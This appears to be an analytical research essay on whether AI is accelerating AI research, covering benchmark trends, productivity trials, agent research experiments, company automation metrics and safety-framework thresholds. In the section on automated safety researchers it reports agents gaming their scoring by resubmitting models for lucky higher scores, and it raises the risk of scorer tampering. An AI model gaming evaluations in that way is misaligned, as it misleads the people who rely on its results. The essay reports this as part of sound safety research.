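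The same comparison is possible with real models, using horizons listed by Understanding AI, a newsletter, and Globaia's figure for April 2026.

| Models compared | Time horizon | Time between them | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3 months |
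| Claude Opus 4.6 to the best model of April 2026 | 12 to 17 hours | 2 months | 4 months |

The doubling time fell sharply once, around the time reasoning models appeared, and has shown no clear trend since. The last two rows depend heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.6, though. If its true horizon was 8 hours instead of 12, they become 4.2 and 1.8 months, and progress seems to be accelerating steeply. Understanding AI notes that the 12-hour score was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier, and contributed greatly to the impression of acceleration.

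Steady progress is a straight line on the ECI, so acceleration would appear as larger gains over equal periods. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 4.8 points between December 2024 and June 2025, by 7.6 in the next six months, and by 7.4 in the six months after that. The first gain is small partly because the period starts just after o1 raised the record by 6 points. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way, but the gains do not seem to have been growing up to mid-2026.

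A higher score appeared in November. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, whereas a rise of 14 points a year from June's record would have given about 168 or 169, a difference of four or five months of progress. But Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models, and Globaia's version also puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than Epoch AI's August table does, so part of the jump may come from the refit. One high score also can't show whether the rate of progress has changed.

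The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the overall rate moved towards tenfold, although neither company was growing faster than before. An index that averages several skills could accelerate for the same reason if some skills improve faster than others.

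### A doubled pace at one company

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Globaia reports that the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from about 15 points a year to 29. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace for this measure. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

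The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders cannot test those models.

When METR added other companies' models to the earlier trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thinks 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, but too low if those rivals had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's scores give some support to the first possibility. In late September 2025 Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind the leader, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Over that period its best score rose by 15.6 points and the overall record by 12.5, so about a fifth of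 Anthropic's gain came from catching up. But if the rivals' 2025 scores were inflated, Anthropic had less catching up to do than these figures suggest.

Even a real doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase. *Scheme*, which Globaia cites, argues that such an increase fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. To tell the two apart, METR would need to measure the pace in later periods and see whether it was still rising.

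### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

The most dramatic rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score in March was 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a different one. A harness is the software that passes information from the test to the model and carries out the model's moves. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it.

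On the standard harness, the score rose by about 62 percentage points from one model to the next. Changing the harness but not the model added another 37. The better model therefore had the larger effect in percentage points, but the order reverses if the scores are treated as chances of success and compared as odds. The better model raised the odds of success about 330-fold, and the better harness raised them a further 600-fold. The 600-fold figure is unreliable because, so close to 100 per cent, a tiny change in the score changes the odds enormously.

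Fully separating the two effects would also require the March model's score on a comparable harness. A score of 1 per cent would suggest that the extra software helps only models that are already good at the task, while 40 per cent would mean that much of the ability was there in March and the standard harness didn't bring it out.

The rise does not qualify as a capability jump, because the test was new and had no trend to depart from. During the first part of the rise, the ECI, a broader index, grew at its usual rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the test in March, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached about 30 per cent in July. Opus 5 was only 6.6 points ahead on the ECI and came out five and a half months later, which works out at 14 points a year, the same as the existing trend. A benchmark can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved while general capability rises at its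 usual rate, because scores change fastest when a model's ability is close to the difficulty of the test.

### Why progress got faster

An input that grows at a constant rate can explain steady progress, but it can't by itself explain why progress sped up. Globaia estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, both before and after progress sped up in 2024, which counts against training compute as the main cause. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Spending could still have helped in other ways, because figures for training compute leave out experiments and the computing power a model uses while answering.

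New training methods are a better explanation for 2024. The speed-up began around when companies started using much more reinforcement learning, and it was strongest in mathematics and programming, which suit this method. Epoch AI also finds that models without reasoning kept improving at only 6 points a year, though they are an imperfect comparison group because companies moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models. Epoch AI can't say which change mattered most, because several happened within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

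This kind of speed-up could be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's training compute, the company can give it ten times as much by raising total compute by 9 per cent. Once reinforcement learning uses half, another tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much total compute. Progress might then slow even if the method works as well as ever.

Training aimed at benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is. Bengio and his co-authors note that developers sometimes optimise for tests in ways that don't carry over well to real use. A constant amount of this would raise scores without affecting the trend for long, so it explains the acceleration only if companies have been doing more of it. That is plausible, because the automatic checks that make a task easy to score also make it easy to use in reinforcement learning. METR found that the models it tested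 performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours. By the spring, METR's tests had already put the task length at which the best models succeed half the time at around 16 hours or more. This gap is strong evidence that benchmark tasks are easier for AI than real ones of the same length. The evidence about growth is weaker, because OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23 per cent in March, and a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend.

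AI's help in research is unlikely to explain the change in 2024, because its effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear in early 2025. It is more likely to explain what has happened since. METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up, as of October 2026, to the use of AI, but calls the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

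### Why the inputs don't add up to shares

In principle, one could estimate each input's contribution to progress by measuring how fast it grows and how much capability that growth adds. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 4.5 ECI points per doubling of either compute or algorithmic efficiency. Applying it to the available growth estimates gives the following yearly gains.

| Input | Growth per year | Predicted ECI gain per year |
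|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | About 10 points |
| Algorithmic efficiency, low estimate | 3-fold | About 7 points |
| Algorithmic efficiency, high estimate | 10-fold | About 15 points |
| Compute and algorithms together | 15- to 50-fold | About 18 to 25 points |

The measured gain is only 14 to 15 points, so even the low estimates predict too much progress. They are less accurate for the years before 2024, when compute alone should have added about 10 points a year but the index rose by 8. Either some of the growth estimates are too high, or doubling compute raises the index by different amounts at different times. The compute figure is also uncertain. Globaia mentions a doubling time of nine months as well, which would mean growth of only 2.5-fold a year. That doesn't fit the more than 10,000-fold increase it reports since 2020.

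Because the explanations overlap, even more precise estimates of algorithmic efficiency wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. If a company buys more chips and its researchers use them to find a better training method, the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency, although it also depended on the chips. The gain counts the same way if an AI system finds the method.

Some companies have begun to publish measures of narrower parts of the process. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time during pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. These figures could help separate progress in pretraining from the effects of later reinforcement learning. But to find out how much of that progress AI caused, a company would have to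 compare research done with AI to similar research done without it.

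## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

METR has made that kind of comparison twice, but for ordinary software work, not AI research. METR (2026) asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

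That result is now mainly of historical interest, because coding tools have changed so much. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI than without it, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

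METR considers the new figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on each of the first five and nine hours on each of the others. AI halves her total working time, but if she submits only the first five tasks, the trial records a saving of 10 per cent. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It thinks AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

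METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent. This method probably overestimates the overall time savings, because the records leave out everything people did without AI.

### Felt and measured gains

Unlike the trials, which measured time, reports from people who use AI are mostly impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of ten, but if she would never have bothered to build it by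 hand, her project may hardly benefit.

Even the lower figures may be too high. After the 2025 trial, METR found that programmers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that finding, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

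Respondents also thought, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. The survey sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. No experiment has checked the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves.

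The trials and the survey measure how much AI adds to its users' output. AI can take over research only if agents can also make progress on their own.

### How far an agent's money goes

METR (2026) proposed comparing AI agents with human researchers using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both make equal progress on the same problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If an agent has a horizon of $3,000, a company with less than that to spend would make more progress with the agent, while a company with much more would make more progress with a human researcher.

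METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Each agent started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on computing and its own running costs. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent cut in training time.

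The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again, because training times vary slightly by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 found a real speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 found one of about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but he called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He would have rejected others as brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score.

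The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

But even the largest of these is small next to the roughly $250,000 worth of time METR estimates people have put into the contest. Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily help. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They strip those quickly, and a second picker of the same height finds little left. The Decoder points out that the test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

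Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports far more dramatic results from a test the company runs on every new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

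The starting code probably explains much of the difference between 52-fold and 1.5 per cent. By March 2026, contestants had made the NanoGPT code more than 30 times as fast, so the agents had to find improvements that many experts had missed. Anthropic warns that its figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows that Claude became much better within a year at optimising code towards a fixed goal, which is one part of AI research.

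### Unpublished questions, judged by the people who answered them

Most research doesn't come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this setup a shadow evaluation. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers for blind review, but a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Review decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

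Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions, with six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model trained on older data is no longer reliable. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

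The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts.

The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that the detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers rejected repeated drafts and identified many of the flaws that the authors later criticized. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed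 their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. Two questions are a tiny sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They include Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. These biases could affect a close decision, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, since the agents' own AI reviewers also recommended rejecting the papers.

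Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, each just before the researcher took a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

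Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so winning 64 per cent of these comparisons doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers half the time only if about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving, although Claude also judged the comparisons.

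### Automated researchers working on safety

Anthropic researchers have also applied agents to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In one project, described in the same essay, agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two people working for a week recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

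*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a broader set of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

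In all ten cases, the best-scoring methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In follow-up audits, another AI tried to provoke the behaviour over a longer conversation, and the methods worked in nearly all of them. When the agents could optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

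The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the highest will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between people and AI. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

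The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring.

Some researchers worry that alignment research will speed up less than capabilities research. An agent can test hundreds of ways to stop a model from flattering users if each test takes half an hour. But other misbehavior might appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and each test of a fix would then take days.

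### Why cheap checks help so much

Agents did best on problems where software could quickly check whether an idea had worked. Quick checking makes up for poor judgement because it allows many attempts. If each idea has a 2 per cent chance of working, an agent that tests five has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and an agent that tests 150 has about a 95 per cent chance.

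The check also has to be reliable. If it wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad ideas, those 150 attempts produce about seven false successes alongside three real ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had this problem in the speedrun, and METR had to run each claimed improvement at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise. In the shadow evaluations, the reliable check was an expert's review, which took days and came only at the end.

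In the experiments where the agents did well, people had also defined success in advance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists four things a system might improve: its behaviour in use, its training, the research process itself, and the evaluator, which is the signal that defines what counts as better. An AI that improved its own evaluator would be doing some of the work that people did in these experiments, and a mistake in the evaluator could send every later step in the wrong direction.

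However, fast checks aren't sufficient. A speedrun result takes less than two minutes to produce, but the agents gained little because no easy improvements were left. The tasks on which agents succeeded were also narrower than the shadow evaluations and probably closer to what companies train their models to do, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of checking.

How much this limits AI research depends on how much of that research needs judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI would keep accelerating its work even if people always had to choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work can be expensive to check. METR notes that a company may learn whether a new pretraining method works on its largest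 models only after spending millions of dollars on computing. Agents can't make 150 attempts at that price, so someone has to judge which few are worth making.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the whole feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues modelled, in which an AI-made improvement makes the next model a better researcher. METR measured whether an agent could improve a training method, but did not use the improved method to train a better agent.

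Chen and colleagues came closer when they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of work, the new model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, while Anthropic's released version scored 72 per cent. The researchers measured the new model's behaviour but not its skill at research.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the test that comes closest to a closed loop. It looks for repeated improvements in a research agent, the program that organises the research. All versions get the same budget, are tested on tasks not used to select them, and are compared with a strong agent developed by people. These conditions guard against mistaking a single lucky rewrite, or gains that come only from a larger budget, for repeated improvement. But the loop only rewrites the agent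 and does not train a new model.

Training a new model is expensive, and the effect of a single improvement would be very hard to see. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the 1.5 per cent speed-up that Opus 4.8 found would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about a tenth of a point. They estimate that each point adds 9 per cent to research productivity, so the next model would be less than 1 per cent better at research. Companies also change many things between models, so this effect could not be distinguished from the effects of the other changes. If AI-made improvements doubled training efficiency, the same figures imply that the next model would be about 50 per cent more productive, which an experiment might detect.

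In one possible experiment, a company could give a model a fixed budget to improve its own training method, then train a successor with the improved method and the same amount of computing power as the original. Both models would then get equal budgets to improve the method further. This second round is needed to separate the successor's skill from the rising difficulty of the problem. Suppose the original model doubles training efficiency in the first round. In the second, the original improves it by another 20 per cent and the successor by 30 per cent. The AI-made improvement produced a better researcher, but progress still slowed sharply, so the feedback loop would not sustain its own acceleration.

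The company would have to train several copies of each model, because chance affects training, and repeat the process over more generations to see whether the advantage grew or faded. It would also need to include unpublished questions and have experts grade the work without knowing which model had done it. Otherwise it might learn only that the successor was better at tasks with automatic scores. Researchers could then use the results to directly estimate the feedback and the delay in Burtsev's model.

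The main difficulty is choosing the size of the model. Researchers could retrain a small model dozens of times, but it might be too weak to do useful research. A frontier model can do some, but training it repeatedly would cost more than anyone is likely to spend on an experiment. A compromise would be to repeat only the later stages of a strong existing model's training. That would be much cheaper, but it couldn't show whether the loop also works for pretraining, where checking an idea costs the most.

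## What AI companies measure, and the thresholds they set

Companies track AI's part in their research with data from code repositories, work chats and staff surveys, which is easier to collect than results from a retraining experiment. Most of these figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on how much faster progress becomes. Researchers disagree about how to convert AI's share of the work into an increase in speed.

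### Code written by AI

In June 2024 Google's researchers reported that AI was completing half of the characters in the company's code. They divided the number of characters that programmers accepted from an autocomplete tool by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters. Leaving pasted text out of that total made the AI share look larger. Four months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. AI use had surely not fallen that much in the meantime, so the two figures probably measure different things.

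Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Merged code has passed the company's checks, but some of it may not have been worth writing. The figure also covers all the company's code, so it doesn't show how much of the training software Claude wrote.

AI can write a large share of a company's code while making its engineers only modestly faster. Suppose engineers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code. If AI wrote all the code instantly, they would still need the other 70 per cent of their time, so they would work only about 1.4 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. In a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit,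 the author guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Anthropic's other figures fit this guess fairly well. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If productivity rose fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average line would be worth half as much as before, and if it rose twofold, a quarter as much.

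### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI takes no part in a task, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models rate the company's work on this scale, using Slack messages and other internal records.

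Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and Anthropic found no area where it worked fully autonomously.

Steady improvement could produce the jump from 1 to 26 per cent, even though it looks like rapid acceleration. Suppose AI involvement varies across tasks along a bell curve, and a task counts as AI-led once it passes a fixed line. If the whole curve moves up at a constant speed and the share of AI-led tasks goes from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, it will reach about 85 per cent six months later and then level off near 100. The share would rise fastest around 50 per cent, although the AI was improving at the same rate throughout.

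The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent of tasks that AI leads used to take 26 per cent of people's time and now take none, research gets about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, because agents do work that nobody would have done by hand. If people led 100 tasks before and agents now add 35 minor ones, agents lead 26 per cent of all tasks without having replaced any human work. How much this matters depends on how the index weights tasks.

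### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. According to GovAI, OpenAI's systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days.

The word "routinely" is probably too favourable. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. If agents succeeded at 50 of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 25 without help.

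An agent that needs help can still save time, but how much depends on the supervision its failed attempts require. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, while an agent needs two hours of supervision per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each success then takes four hours of human time on average, only a third less than without the agent. A published success rate would be much more informative if OpenAI also reported the hours of supervision.

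In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Coding shares and automation levels show who does the work. OpenAI has also published a measure of the result, its pretrained models' perplexity on text kept out of the training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 per cent to about 40 per cent, and then to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki argues that such small gains in prediction brought large and unexpected gains in ability, and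 that perplexity will stay informative after today's benchmarks become too easy.

Perplexity doesn't capture what companies add to a model after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. General capability rose a great deal over much of that time, with GPT-5 scoring about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

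Comparing companies is harder still, because their models divide text into pieces in different ways, and predicting a whole word is a different task from predicting half of one. OpenAI itself changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

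### How the frameworks define "too fast"

The leading companies have safety frameworks that list which AI capabilities should prompt them to take extra precautions. Anthropic's includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company assesses by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress.

In a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic calculated the threshold using effective training compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. The threshold was two years of that growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Because the growth is exponential, doubling its pace squares the yearly multiple instead of doubling it to 70.

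OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of one generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

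These levels may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set years earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two levels for machine-learning research. The first applies when people have used AI to make progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

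| Threshold | Baseline | Multiple | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Earlier pace of progress (2018–2024 in the 2025 text) | 2 | Sustained (one year in the 2025 text) |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers' work in 2024 | One capable assistant each | None given |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed test) | Time per model generation in 2024 | 5 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Historical pace of progress | "Substantially" faster, with no fixed figure | None given |
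| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that improves AI | Full automation at similar cost | None given |

Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern progress that has already happened. A company can test a model's abilities before using it, but can only confirm a sustained acceleration after months of faster progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes both kinds of threshold, so its researcher test could provide a warning before its speed test does. The 2025 text of Anthropic's threshold allowed the company to act on a projected acceleration as well as an observed one, which shortens the delay but requires a forecast.

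Companies can also limit how capable AI becomes instead of how quickly it improves. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safety measures and human abilities improve. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other tests to measure how close a model is to a threshold. Under such a rule, slow and fast developers would have to stop at the same point. But if the limit used perplexity alone, reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to the limit.

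### The same progress under five tests

A single year of progress can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 9 points a year on a capability index from 2018 to 2024, and 15 points in 2024 itself. In 2026 they improve by 30 points a year for six months, then slow back to 15 points a year, so they gain 22.5 points over the whole year. New chips account for a third of the extra speed in the fast half-year, and AI accounts for the rest.

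| Test | Gain required | Actual gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2018–2024 average, over a year | 18 points | 22.5 | Passed |
| Twice the 2024 pace, over a year | 30 points | 22.5 | Missed |
| Twice the 2024 pace, over six months | 15 points | 15 | Passed |
| Twice the 2024 pace, over six months, counting only AI's contribution | 15 points | 12.5 | Missed |
| Five times the 2024 pace, over six months | 37.5 points | 15 | Missed |

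An early baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because progress used to be slower. A long required duration makes it harder to reach and delays the result. Requiring AI to be the cause makes it harder still. This requirement is the most difficult to check, because the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. The choice of index also matters, since OpenAI's speed test counts model generations and a company largely decides for itself what to call a new generation.

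### Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold

Anthropic released a safety report, called a system card, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In it, the company concluded that no sustained twofold acceleration had occurred. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for a model in the smaller Haiku series put it at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate of about 1.9 times came from adding more recent internal models.

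In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam took the companies' charts as evidence against an intelligence explosion and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That reading is weaker now that the agents' success rate on some of these tasks has doubled. His broader doubt about an intelligence explosion is harder to dismiss, because the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose at least 26-fold in six months while the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers all companies, kept rising at about 14 points a year. Either AI-led work adds much less to progress than its share suggests, or the effect is so far visible mainly inside Anthropic.

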